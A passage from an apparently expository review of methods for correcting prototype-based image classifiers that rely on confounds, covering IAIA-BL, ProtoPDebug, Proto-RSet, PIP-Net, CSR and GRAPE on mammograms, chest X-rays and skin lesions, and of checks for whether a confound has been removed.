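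Besides the 30 detailed masks, IAIA-BL used boxes that radiologists had drawn around the lesion in every image. On images without a detailed mask, the loss penalized activation outside the box. Each training step used 75 images with boxes and 10 with masks. A hospital with 30 detailed masks and no boxes would therefore give its network much less guidance than IAIA-BL had.

The loss changes the backbone as well as the prototypes, since the two train together. In ProtoPDebug, by contrast, the pretrained layers stay frozen.

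Barnett and colleagues also changed how the network turns an activation map into a score. ProtoPNet uses the single highest activation. IAIA-BL averages the highest 5% of activations, which is nine cells in its 14 by 14 grid, because the edge of a lesion extends over several cells. As a side effect, averaging weakens small confounds. If a printed mark scores 6.8 in one cell and every other cell scores 0.7, the highest activation is 6.8, but the average of the top nine is only 1.4. Averaging does not weaken healthy tissue in this way, because healthy tissue can easily fill nine cells.

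### From the edge of the mass to the risk of cancer

IAIA-BL makes its prediction in two steps. It first classifies the margin, the edge of the mass, as circumscribed (sharp), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated. Radiologists use the same categories to judge how suspicious a mass is. The network then computes a malignancy score from the three margin scores alone:

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

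The probability of cancer is the logistic function of (malignancy score − 155)/100. Raising the spiculated score by 10 multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.8, and raising the circumscribed score by 10 divides them by about 5. Both effects agree with medical knowledge, so a radiologist can check this step by reading one line.

Training for the second step starts only after the first has finished, so the malignancy labels can't influence the prototypes. Using two steps also restricts how a confound such as tissue density can affect the predicted risk of cancer. Density can affect the prediction only by changing one of the margin scores, whereas a network that predicts cancer directly from the image has no such restriction.

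### Accuracy and activation precision

Barnett and colleagues left out two further margin categories, obscured and microlobulated, which reduced the collection to 516 images. They kept 78 for testing and compared IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, a network without prototypes. VGG-16 has no activation maps, so they used two versions of Grad-CAM, a technique that estimates after training which parts of an image influenced the network's prediction.

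| Measure on the test images | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| AUROC for malignancy | 0.84 | Not reported | 0.87 |
| Activation precision, whole lesion | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 or 0.53 |
| Activation precision, marked part of the margin | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 or 0.24 |

IAIA-BL classified margins as well as the unconstrained network, VGG-16, did. It was slightly worse at predicting malignancy, but the difference is well within the margin of error for a test of 75 images. The comparison may even favor VGG-16, because the researchers chose the version that was most accurate on the test images. Radiologists who estimated the risk of cancer for the same masses reached an AUROC of 0.91. They had more information than the network but worked on ordinary consumer monitors.

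The difference in activation precision is much larger. About half of ProtoPNet's strongest activation fell outside the lesion, compared with 6% of IAIA-BL's. The lower figure of 0.41 shows that IAIA-BL often highlighted the lesion without singling out the part of the margin the radiologist marked. This is partly because each grid cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and a spike can be much thinner than that.

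IAIA-BL also averages over nine cells, so the marks don't account for all of its improvement over ProtoPNet. Barnett and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes when they tuned the model on validation images. Activation precision was higher with a fine-annotation loss weight of 0.001 than without the loss, so the marks did move the prototypes onto the lesions. But models without the loss also had some of the highest AUROCs, and weights of 0.002 or more reduced AUROC. The gain in accuracy over ProtoPNet therefore probably comes from the averaging, which is also the researchers' explanation.

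*Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models for Breast Cancer* (Kim, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how the loss and the averaging each affect performance, and extends the method to all five margin categories. The extension matters in practice because just over half of the masses in the 2021 collection had obscured margins.

### Whether the network still uses the surrounding tissue

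As with the birds, the features in the matched cells may come partly from outside the marked region even when activation precision is high. IAIA-BL's backbone is built from the layers of VGG-16, and the sizes of those layers imply that each cell can depend on a 196-by-196-pixel area of a 224-by-224 image. Pixels near the center of that area usually affect the cell most, but a cell in the middle of a lesion can still encode the density of the surrounding tissue. The penalty of Ross and colleagues addresses this more directly because it applies to the influence of the pixels themselves.

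The AUROCs can't settle the matter either, because the test images come from the same health system as the training images. Barnett and colleagues suggest testing the loss on images with known confounds but did not do so themselves.

A prototype can also mislead even when it activates in the right place. IAIA-BL misclassified one spiculated mass as circumscribed because it matched the smooth upper part of the margin and missed the spikes below. Activation precision would still be perfect if all of that activation lay inside the lesion.

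### What an expert can change after training

The radiologist drew the masks before training, without seeing any prototypes. IAIA-BL is therefore an example of expert supervision, not of a correction loop like ProtoPDebug's.

In a shorter workshop version of the study, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, the expert's one option after training is to dismiss a prediction whose reasoning looks wrong. This may protect that patient, but the model will make the same mistake with the next one.

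The full study also proposes that experts prune prototypes that are not medically relevant. The researchers pruned four of the original 15 prototypes because they were duplicates, not because an expert had found a confound in them. Pruning them lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

They also trained a variant that could take its prototypes only from the 30 images with detailed masks. Before pruning, its AUROC was 0.965, compared with 0.955 for the standard version, but eight of its 15 prototypes were duplicates. They removed these and a ninth, which was assigned to indistinct margins but had a larger weight for circumscribed ones. A program can find that kind of error by checking the weights, without anyone looking at an image.

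### Smaller prototypes and images without lesions

IAIA-BL's prototypes often cover the whole lesion, so the radiologist has to work out which features of the margin matter. In 2024, Yang, Barnett and colleagues tried to fix this in *FPN-IAIA-BL* by using prototypes of several sizes. Their network compares prototypes with four feature grids, ranging from 14 by 14 cells to 56 by 56, and the designer chooses which grid each prototype uses. In the paper's tests, prototypes on the second-finest grid were best at picking out specific parts of the margin.

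They also changed the score to the average of the highest similarities minus the average over the whole grid, so a prototype that matches every part of the image equally well scores zero. This should help against some diffuse confounds. For example, if higher contrast raised the similarity by the same amount in every cell, the score would stay the same.

Yang and colleagues also added a fourth class of images, which show breast tissue without a lesion, to prevent classification by elimination. With only three classes, a network can label a margin as indistinct because it has found neither spikes nor a sharp edge. The prototypes for indistinct margins then contribute little to the classification and may show anything. The images without a lesion also lack spikes and sharp lesion edges, so elimination no longer identifies an indistinct margin. The masks for these images mark everything as irrelevant.

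The loss in IAIA-BL penalizes all prototypes of other classes equally, while the new version has a separate setting for each combination of prototype class and image class. A radiologist chose the settings, since some confusions between margins are worse than others.

Radiologists on the team found the prototypes for circumscribed and spiculated margins convincing, but those for indistinct margins often activated outside the lesion. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because healthy tissue also has soft boundaries. Average AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.95 for IAIA-BL. They attribute the lower score to the larger network being harder to train. They report no activation precision, so it is unclear whether the new prototypes activate on the lesion more reliably overall.

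### Training on images with the lesion removed

A lesion mask can also show the network what an image would look like without the lesion. In *Using Counterfactual Information for Breast Classification Diagnosis* (2024), Cardoso, Santiago and Nascimento had a ProtoPNet classify each training image twice, once as usual and once with the grid cells that cover the lesion removed. For the second prediction, the correct answer becomes "no lesion" or "benign". A network that relies on the surrounding tissue will give the same answer both times and get the second one wrong, so training reduces the weight it gives to that tissue.

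The removal happens after the backbone has processed the image, so neighboring cells may still contain traces of the lesion. The published formula is also puzzling. It multiplies the distances between prototypes and cells by a mask of zeros and ones, which, taken literally, sets some distances to zero. ProtoPNet treats a distance of zero as a perfect match, with an activation of 9.2, so the program presumably does something else.

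Cardoso and colleagues tested six versions of the method on INbreast, a public collection of 410 mammograms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the network's accuracy on positive images and its accuracy on negative images, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Method | Balanced accuracy | Share of activation inside the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion or no lesion | Ordinary ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.12 |
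| Lesion or no lesion | Six new versions | 0.49 to 0.72 | 0.06 to 0.37 |
| Benign or malignant | Ordinary ProtoPNet | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Benign or malignant | Six new versions | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.22 to 0.46 |

The new versions beat the ordinary network on both measures in 10 of the 12 comparisons that used the full set of random changes to the training images (flips, rotations, skewing and shearing). With only flips and rotations, they did so in one of four. The ordinary network was also unstable. Its balanced accuracy at telling benign from malignant fell from 0.67 to 0.48 with the smaller set of changes. Cardoso and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so chance may account for some of the gains.

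The share of activation inside the lesion is not directly comparable to IAIA-BL's much higher 0.94. IAIA-BL's figure includes only the top 5% of pixels in an image cropped around the lesion, while this one includes all activation across a whole mammogram, where many weak matches add up. Still, even the best version had more than half of its activation outside the lesion.

### Three marked squares against 200 masks

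None of the mammography studies tested a network on images from which a known confound was missing. Bontempelli and colleagues tested the fine-annotation loss this way in their experiment with colored squares. Three of the five bird species had a square in every training photograph, and the test photographs had none. They trained IAIA-BL several times, varying the number of photographs that had masks, and compared it with ProtoPDebug, which received one cut-out of each square. There were about 40 training photographs per species, or roughly 200 in total, and about 120 of them had a square.

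| Method | Marks | Result on photographs without squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ProtoPNet | None | Far below a network trained without squares |
| IAIA-BL | 3 masks | No better than the ordinary ProtoPNet |
| IAIA-BL | Masks on 5% of photographs (about 10) or 20% (about 40) | Better with more masks |
| IAIA-BL | Masks on all photographs (about 200) | Still below a network trained without squares |
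| ProtoPDebug | 3 cut-outs | Equal to a network trained without squares |

All the methods classified the training photographs almost perfectly and differed only in the test. Masks and cut-outs were both available from the start of training, so the experiment compares how well they instruct the network. It doesn't count the time a person would need to find the squares among the prototypes.

Three masks had no measurable effect because each one applies to a single photograph. The network can satisfy the penalty on those three and still use the squares in the other 117 or so photographs that have them. A cut-out of the blue square instead constrains the prototype itself, which is the same in every photograph.

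It is less obvious why masks on all the photographs were not enough. One possible reason is that the squares were placed at random. If a mask traces the bird's outline and the square lands on the bird, the square counts as relevant, and a prototype can match it there without penalty.

Another possible reason is the strength of the penalty. Bontempelli and colleagues gave the fine-annotation loss a weight of 0.001, the value from the mammography study, and their own forgetting loss a weight of 100. The weights aren't directly comparable, because one loss combines thousands of pixels and the other uses a single activation per class, but a rough calculation shows how much the penalties differ. Suppose a prototype scores 6.8 on a square that fills one of 49 grid cells and 0.7 everywhere else, and count the whole photograph as irrelevant for simplicity. Reducing the score on the square to 0.7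 lowers the weighted fine-annotation loss for that photograph from about 0.27 to 0.16, and the weighted forgetting loss from 136 to 14.

A higher weight might therefore have helped IAIA-BL, though it would also have strengthened the penalty on prototypes of other classes for matching a masked photograph anywhere. Bontempelli and colleagues tried other weights and report inconsistent results. They also developed one of the two methods they compared, and researchers generally know better how to tune their own. A test by a team with no stake in either method would be more convincing.

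### Why the result may not carry over to mammograms

Healthy breast tissue varies in appearance, unlike the identical squares, so a radiologist would need many cut-outs to cover it. Some of these, such as a cut-out of healthy tissue with a soft boundary, may closely resemble an indistinct margin. Forbidding them would push the prototypes for indistinct margins away from the feature they are supposed to match.

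A mask avoids this conflict because it marks a place in the image. A soft boundary can be relevant at the edge of a lesion and irrelevant a few centimeters away. But a prototype contains no information about position, so the network has to learn that distinction from how the patches look. If the two boundaries have nearly the same features, no prototype can match one without matching the other, however many images the radiologist marks. This may be why Yang and colleagues' prototypes for indistinct margins kept activating outside the lesion even after training with masks.

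Cut-outs have a clearer advantage for confounds that look alike wherever they appear, such as a letter printed in the corner of an X-ray. One cut-out of the letter could cover even the copies that overlap the breast, whereas a box around the lesion would not exclude a letter that fell inside it.

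## Correcting models for chest X-rays, skin lesions and other medical images

Bontempelli and colleagues also tried cut-outs on chest X-rays, to correct a ProtoPNet that was supposed to recognize COVID-19.

### Two labels from two collections

They used the same images as DeGrave and colleagues, who had found that a classifier trained on these images relied heavily on confounds. Some confounds came from the way hospitals took the images and others from annotations, such as text printed on the X-ray.

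The makeup of the training set helps explain this. It had 250 images of COVID-19 patients and 7,390 images without any disease, from two public collections. One of them, ChestX-ray14, appeared in 2017, before COVID-19, so all 250 positive images must come from the other. If most of the negative images come from ChestX-ray14, anything that distinguishes the two collections, such as the lettering or the position of the patient's arms, also predicts the label.

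The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images from two other collections, so lettering found only in the training images no longer helped. This is a stricter test than one on images from the same source. The test set may still contain confounds, because its positive and negative images probably come from different collections too. For example, if several hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, signs of the bed could correlate with the label in both the training and the test images.

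The classifier that DeGrave and colleagues examined covered COVID-19 and 14 other conditions. Bontempelli and colleagues reduced the task to COVID-19 or no disease, which made confounds easier to identify. Members of their laboratory inspected the prototypes four times, marking only obvious confounds, and retrained the network three times. They took forbidden patches only from images on which the prototype activated, since other images did not affect predictions. They took valid patches from images with or without activation, to make the prototype activate on parts of the lungs it had missed.

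The forgetting loss had a weight of 200, twice its weight in the bird experiments. Toward the end, the researchers cut the weights of the cluster and separation losses to a quarter and switched on the remembering loss to adjust prototypes that were only partly wrong.

Each class had two prototypes, but in every round only one of them activated noticeably. Deleting that prototype would have left its class with almost no evidence, so retraining was the only practical correction.

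### What an F1 score of 0.54 means

After the last retraining, F1 on the test images had risen from 0.26 to 0.54. Bontempelli and colleagues don't say whether this is the F1 for COVID-19 alone or the average over both classes, which they used for the birds with colored squares. The table shows how some very simple strategies would score on the same 1,744 images.

| Strategy | F1 for COVID-19 | Average F1 over both classes |
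|---|---|---|
| Always answer "COVID-19" | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Always answer "no disease" | 0 | 0.40 |
| Answer "COVID-19" at random for 34% of images | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Classify 55% of each class correctly | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The ordinary ProtoPNet's score of 0.26 is probably an average over both classes. It matches the average F1 for always answering "COVID-19", and Bontempelli and colleagues report that this network predicted COVID-19 too often. A network that does so should have an F1 closer to 0.51 for the COVID-19 class alone.

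If so, the corrected network did only slightly better than random guessing. Switching from giving every image the same answer to guessing at random would raise the score from 0.26 to 0.50, which is most of the improvement. If 0.54 is instead the F1 for COVID-19 alone, it is barely above the 0.51 for calling every patient positive, so the network would be useless for diagnosis in either case.

The network classified nearly everyone as positive even though 97% of its training images were negative, possibly because its prototype for "no disease" matched something peculiar to ChestX-ray14. In images without that feature, the negative class would lose most of its score, just as the auklet class does without its blue square. If this is right, forbidding the confound would stop the network from making this mistake but wouldn't teach it what COVID-19 looks like in a lung.

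The low final score therefore doesn't show that the correction failed. The network may have stopped using the marked confounds and had little else to base its predictions on. With only 250 positive images, it may not have learned the signs of the disease well. It may also have used confounds that nobody marked, including some inside the lungs. Bontempelli and colleagues expect that a specialist's feedback on the lungs would improve the network further, but did not test this.

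### When a network has nothing worth correcting

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* tried a simpler correction, having people disable unwanted prototypes in networks that classify images of fractures and skin cancer. The study concludes that such networks have "potential for advanced model debugging". However, disabling a prototype helps only if the remaining ones are enough for the diagnosis.

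*MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which presents a different self-explaining classifier for chest X-rays, reports that PIP-Net learned very little on a task with 14 labels. The test set had 668 images derived from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. PIP-Net reached an AUROC of 0.84 for "no finding" and 0.61 for "support devices", which include tubes and pacemakers. It scored zero on every measure for the other 12 labels, among them pneumonia and collapsed lung.

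The zeros for sensitivity and specificity probably mean that the evaluation could not score PIP-Net's output, which the study calls "degenerate". They can't be ordinary test results, because a classifier that scored zero on both would be wrong about every image, and reversing its answers would make it perfect. The problem could come from how the researchers trained or tested PIP-Net, so it doesn't prove that PIP-Net is unable to learn these diseases.

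PIP-Net can learn simpler chest X-ray tasks. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.94 for PIP-Net trained on TBX11K, a dataset for diagnosing tuberculosis. On VinDr-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, its F1 was only 0.45.

If a network hasn't learned to recognize pneumonia, a doctor can't fix that by disabling its confounded prototypes. This could stop the network from basing predictions on a hospital marking, but it would then have nothing else to base them on.

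Disabling a prototype for the whole network can be too crude when the prototype is a confound for only some labels. A chest drain, for example, is a confound for a collapsed lung, but the label "support devices" is meant to cover it. Since PIP-Net's classes can share prototypes, one prototype for tubing could serve both labels. The right correction would set its weight to zero for the collapsed lung and keep it unchanged for support devices.

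### The skin-lesion prototype that Proto-RSet would not remove

Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on HAM10000, which contains 11,720 images of benign and malignant skin lesions in seven categories. They then used Proto-RSet to edit the network's final layer. They wanted to remove the ten of its 21 prototypes that they had judged to be duplicates or outside the lesion.

Proto-RSet removed nine prototypes, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. This gain is very small, equal to seven more correct answers if a tenth of the images were in the test set. Some of the nine prototypes were only duplicates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing confounds. Accuracy over seven categories can also hide harmful changes, since a network could improve on harmless moles while missing more melanomas.

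The tenth prototype also appeared to be confounded, but according to Proto-RSet, removing it would raise the training loss above the limit. Donnelly and colleagues tested this warning by deleting the prototype anyway, computing a new set of final layers and repeating the other nine removals. Test accuracy was then 57.9%, 12.5 percentage points below the original network's.

They conclude that Proto-RSet correctly prevented an unreasonable edit, which would mean that the prototype carried real information even though it seemed to focus on the wrong place. This is possible, because a cell next to the lesion may also encode the lesion's edge, and the surrounding skin may itself be relevant to the diagnosis. A dermatologist could judge that relevance better than a programmer.

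The prototype could also have been indispensable for a simpler reason. The network had an average of three prototypes per category, and each could count only toward its own category. If the tenth prototype was the last one in its category, deleting it would leave that category with a fixed score of zero, and the network would rarely predict it. If that category made up an eighth of the test images and the network had previously classified all of them correctly, losing it would be enough to explain the drop. Deleting the prototype could have this effect even if the prototype was confounded.

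Alternatively, the prototype may have shown a confound that was also present in the test images. HAM10000 combines images from several sources. If one source contributed many images of a particular disease, its lighting or camera could help predict that disease in both the training and test sets. Removing the prototype would then lower test accuracy because the correction worked.

The warning and the accuracy test can't distinguish between these readings, because both use images from the same collection. A test on images from another clinic could help, because a prototype that shows the disease should still be useful there.

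The network with 71.0% accuracy is only partly corrected, because it still contains a prototype that the researchers wanted to remove. A hospital with the same problem would have to choose between keeping a suspicious prototype and accepting a large drop in measured accuracy.

### A doctor discards 14 prototypes

In a rare case of expert feedback, Huy and colleagues asked a doctor to review the prototypes of a tuberculosis network and discard the unsuitable ones.

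The CSR network is easier for a doctor to inspect than a ProtoPNet because each prototype belongs to a named finding, such as an opacity or an enlarged heart. The network first learns from labeled images to detect which findings are present and roughly where they are. For each finding in an image, it averages the features of the grid cells, giving more weight to cells with stronger evidence of that finding. Further training condenses these averages into 100 prototypes per finding. The final layer predicts the disease from the similarity scores of all 1,400 prototypes.

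For each prototype, the doctor looked at a training image with the matching area highlighted. If a prototype labeled "opacity" highlighted a printed letter, for instance, the doctor would know it was wrong without guessing what it was meant to show. The review reduced the number of prototypes from 1,400 to 1,386.

Besides F1, Huy and colleagues measured how often the network used the right part of the image for tuberculosis. For each image, they took the prototype that contributed most to the diagnosis and checked whether its strongest match fell inside the box around the lesion.

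| Network | F1 | Strongest match inside the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the number of prototypes | 8.8% |
| PIP-Net | 0.94 | 19.5% |
| CSR before the review | 0.944 | 60.9% |
| CSR after the review | 0.940 | 79.5% |

Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a network relied on confounds. ProtoPNet and PIP-Net diagnosed the test images almost as well as CSR, but their strongest evidence usually lay outside the lesion. The doctor's review slightly lowered the network's F1 but helped it find the lesion much more often. Huy and colleagues suggest that the original network's higher F1 may have come from confounds.

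This is plausible, but a difference of 0.004 could also be due to chance. The improvement in location is much larger, and came from discarding just 1% of the prototypes. A few prototypes may have been the top contributor in many images, so discarding them would have moved a better one into first place. The measure covers only the top prototype in each image, and lower-ranked ones could still add a confound's influence to the total.

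Huy and colleagues claim that discarding a confounded prototype effectively cancels the confound's influence. Their results don't establish this, because other prototypes may still match the confound, and they didn't test the edited network on images without the confound.

There is also some doubt about CSR's performance before the doctor's review. Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *GRAPE*, built their own version of CSR and trained it on the same tuberculosis collection. Over five runs, its strongest match fell inside the lesion in only 9.4% of cases on average, and its F1 averaged 0.73. They used different training settings and divided the images differently, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. They attribute the low rate partly to their coarse 7 by 7 grid. Even so, the gap is far larger than the improvement from the doctor's review, and they did not repeat the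 review on their version.

### Corrections that last for one patient

CSR also lets a doctor correct the network while it is diagnosing a patient. The doctor can reject a finding, which sets the scores of all its prototypes to zero. The doctor can also draw positive boxes on the X-ray around areas the network should consider and negative boxes around areas it should ignore.

The program multiplies each similarity by 1 inside a positive box, by 0 inside a negative box and by a number α everywhere else. Huy and colleagues set α to 0.2. Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 0.9 to a printed letter, 0.6 to a cloudy area of the lung and at most 0.5 to anything else. The network uses the highest value, so the prototype's score is 0.9 and comes from the letter. If the doctor draws a negative box around the letter and a positive one around the cloudy area, the letter's value drops to 0 and the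 cloudy area's stays at 0.6. All other values are now at most 0.1, so the score is 0.6 and comes from the lung.

Drawing only the negative box would work less well. Taken literally, the formula would also reduce the cloudy area to 0.12, because that area would be outside both kinds of box. This would remove the confound but also weaken the real evidence.

None of this changes the stored prototypes or the final layer. If the next patient's X-ray has the same letter, the prototype will again score 0.9 on it, and the doctor will have to draw the boxes again. If the doctor misses the letter, the prediction will stay uncorrected.

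To measure the benefit, Huy and colleagues asked for help only when the probabilities of the two most likely diagnoses differed by less than 0.3.

| Who helped and how | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.944 |
| Non-expert drew boxes | 0.945 |
| Medical student drew boxes | 0.947 |
| Medical student rejected findings | 0.951 |
| Medical student did both | 0.949 |
| Program used the annotated lesion boxes | 0.949 |

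The gains are small, partly because the network was already accurate on these images. Requesting feedback only on uncertain cases also misses errors that a strong confound is likely to cause. In the invented bird example, the albatross with a blue square scores 7.5 as an auklet and 4.8 as an albatross. With only these two classes, softmax gives auklet, the wrong class, a probability of 94%, so the network would not flag this image for feedback.

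### When the network disagrees with the clinician

*GRAPE* builds on CSR and adds a check on the doctor's boxes. When a doctor draws a box and names a finding, the program averages the similarities inside the box for every finding. If another finding's average is more than 0.05 above the named one's, the program displays a warning. For example, it displays a warning if the doctor marks active tuberculosis, which averages 0.40, and old, healed tuberculosis averages 0.48.

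The check runs before the program applies the box, and it doesn't change the prediction or the model. Khanbayov and colleagues say it protects against mistakes that could damage the stored prototypes. But in the box-drawing method they build on, a mistaken box affects only the patient whose image the doctor is marking.

No clinicians took part in the test. Khanbayov and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some of the boxes in 207 annotated pairs of image and finding. With an added filter to reduce false alarms, the check caught 85% of the wrong labels and flagged 16% of the correct ones. They chose the filter's setting using the same images, so these figures may be optimistic. When they lowered the false alarm rate to 3.4%, the check caught only 44.5% of the errors. Without the filter, the check flagged 73% of the correct boxes in a collection with 14 findings.

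The check can also discourage a correct answer. It treats a disagreement as a possible mistake by the doctor, but the network may be wrong if it relies on a confound. Suppose the network has learned to associate a chest drain with a collapsed lung, and a doctor draws a box around an infection that the drain crosses. The similarities inside the box may favor the collapsed lung, so the doctor gets a warning despite being right. Recording these disagreements could help reveal confounded prototypes, though *GRAPE* does not test this.

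A clinician can change the model itself by adding a new finding. The program creates 100 prototypes for the finding, and can initialize them from a text description and then train them on as few as one labeled image. The new prototypes remain available for later patients, and the existing ones stay unchanged.

Adding good prototypes to make up for a confounded one still affects other findings. On the collection with 14 findings, F1 for deciding whether an X-ray showed any finding fell by up to 6.7 points. In boxes drawn around other findings, the finding with the highest average changed in 19% to 46% of cases. A hospital that adds prototypes this way would therefore need to retest the diagnoses it did not mean to change.

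## Checking whether the confound is gone

The table lists four ways to check whether a corrected prototype network still depends on a confound, ordered from easiest to most demanding.

| Check | The network passes if | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The removed prototype has zero weight for every class | Other prototypes that respond to the confound |
| Activation | No remaining prototype activates on the confound | Prototypes that match the object but also respond to a confound beside it, and confounds without an outline |
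| Pasting and erasing | Adding or erasing the confound doesn't change predictions | Confounds nobody has thought of, and differences between pasted and real ones |
| Clean test set | Accuracy holds where the confound is absent or no longer goes with the label, or at another hospital | Confounds that the test images share with the training images, and errors in small groups of images |

The weight check takes almost no time, but it only confirms that the edit took place. It needs repeating after any later training, since a removed prototype can regain weight.

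For the activation check, a program can run every remaining prototype on images that contain the confound and count how often the strongest match falls on the confound. This requires a record of where the confound is in each image. The check also relies on the activation map, which shows the best-matching cell but not the pixels that produced the match.

Pasting and erasing avoids this problem because it tests the predictions themselves. It measures the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. But the edit can have side effects. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes one in images whose top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 as a confound. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so blacking out the digit leaves an area that looks more like a 1 and can still influence the prediction.

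### An invented network that passes two checks and fails the third

Suppose the auklet network from the earlier example has been corrected. The blue-square prototype now has zero weight, and the auklet wing prototype has a weight of 1.5. The square often lay beside the wing in the training photographs, so the wing prototype partly reflects the square's effect on the neighboring grid cell.

The table shows what happens when a tester pastes a blue square beside the wing of an albatross.

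| Albatross photograph | Squared distance to auklet wing prototype | Wing activation | Auklet total | Albatross total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without square | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | Albatross |
| With square beside the wing | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | Auklet (wrong) |

The square still changes the prediction, even though the network passes both checks. It passes the weight check because the square prototype has no weight, and the activation check because the auklet wing prototype matches most strongly on a wing in both versions.

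The tester then repeats the experiment on 100 albatross photographs and 100 auklet photographs, with these results:

| Edit | Flips before correction | Flips after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Paste a blue square beside the albatross's wing | 96 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Paste a blue square in a corner, far from the albatross | 95 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Paste a gray square beside the albatross's wing | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
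| Erase the blue square from a marked auklet | 58 of 100 | 17 of 100 |

The gray square shows how often any pasted object changes the prediction. Subtracting its two flips from each count leaves 94 before the correction and 29 after, so the correction removed about two-thirds of the dependence on the confound. If the tester had pasted squares only in the corners, the network would have seemed fully corrected.

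The flip rate also misses changes too small to alter the prediction. If the albatross total were 4.8 instead of 3.0, the square would still raise the auklet total by 1.4, but the prediction would stay the same. Recording the change in class scores would catch these effects. The number of photographs matters too, because even zero flips in 100 photographs would be compatible with a true flip rate of about 3%.

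### Why test images should contradict the confound

A confounded network can look sound when the test set lacks the confound. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They trained ordinary classifiers, without prototypes, on versions that differed in how often the background matched the type of bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background that the network classifies worst. On gray backgrounds, the groups differ only by type of bird.

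| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, plain gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The three networks are almost equally accurate on gray backgrounds, because a gray background contains no misleading cues about the bird. Only images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water reveal a network's dependence on the background.

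Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on images in which the diagnosis matched the patient's sex 95% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.79 both on the original test set and on one in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated. On a test set with the correlation reversed, it fell to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. A reversed test set is very sensitive to dependence on the confound, though it doesn't predict how the network will perform in a hospital.

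Average accuracy can also hide the errors. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple classifier on photographs of skin lesions, some of which included a ruler. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy was zero, so it misclassified every image in one combination of diagnosis and ruler presence.

Testing at another hospital may reveal confounds nobody has identified, but the result is harder to interpret. If the new hospital uses the same markings as the old one, accuracy can stay high even though the network still depends on them. Accuracy can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a different scanner or older patients.

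### What the corrections in the Proto-RSet study did to accuracy

Donnelly and colleagues applied four correction methods to the prototypes that each of the 31 participants had chosen to remove. They then measured accuracy on unaltered validation images, which had no colored squares.

| Method | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Standard deviation | Average computing time (minutes) |
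|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | −0.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| ProtoPDebug | +0.8 | 10.4 | 93.7 |
| Zeroing | −6.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Zeroing and retraining the final layer | −0.6 | 0.6 | 8.4 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its results varied so much between participants that the average is uncertain by almost four points either way. Some of its models were much less accurate than the original. Proto-RSet and zeroing with retraining had nearly the same small effect on accuracy, so Proto-RSet's advantage was its speed and the guarantee that removed prototypes stay removed. The comparison of times favors the slower methods, because Proto-RSet's 2.1 minutes include every update during a participant's session, while the others removed all the prototypes in a single pass.

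Removing confounded prototypes may not raise accuracy on images without squares. A square prototype has a low activation on these images whatever the species, so removing it would fix few errors. The errors are more likely to come from poor wing and head prototypes. Proto-RSet doesn't change these prototypes and only refits their weights, using training images that still contain the squares.

Half of the 200 species never had squares, so there was less to gain from removing confounded prototypes. Participants also removed many prototypes that were not clearly confounded, and losing good ones lowers accuracy. The 6.4-point drop from zeroing their weights alone suggests that the removed prototypes contributed to the scores even on unmarked images. Refitting the other weights recovered nearly all of that loss.

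The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether the corrected networks still depended on the squares. A better test would be to paste one species' square onto photographs of another and compare how often this changes the network's prediction before and after correction.

### Why 21 and seven prototypes are not 6.3% and 0.5% of the same network

Donnelly and colleagues also ran an activation check. They used the looser standard for confounded prototypes and the feedback of one participant, chosen at random from those who had found all 27 clear cases.

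| Method | Confounded prototypes left | Share of all prototypes | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 21 | 6.3% | About 330 |
| Proto-RSet | 7 | 0.5% | About 1,400 |

ProtoPDebug left three times as many confounded prototypes as Proto-RSet, but the percentage was more than 12 times as high because its network was much smaller. Proto-RSet kept most of the original 1,509 prototypes, while ProtoPDebug's network had less than a quarter as many as Proto-RSet's. Donnelly and colleagues do not explain this difference. Many prototypes may have become duplicates during retraining, and the researchers may have counted each set of duplicates once.

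Whether it is fairer to compare counts or percentages of confounded prototypes depends on how much each prototype contributes to the score. A confounded prototype may supply most of its species' score when there are 330 prototypes for 200 species, but with 1,400 it typically shares the score with about six others. Refitting can also give one prototype a much larger weight than the rest, so neither the count nor the percentage measures how much the squares influence predictions.

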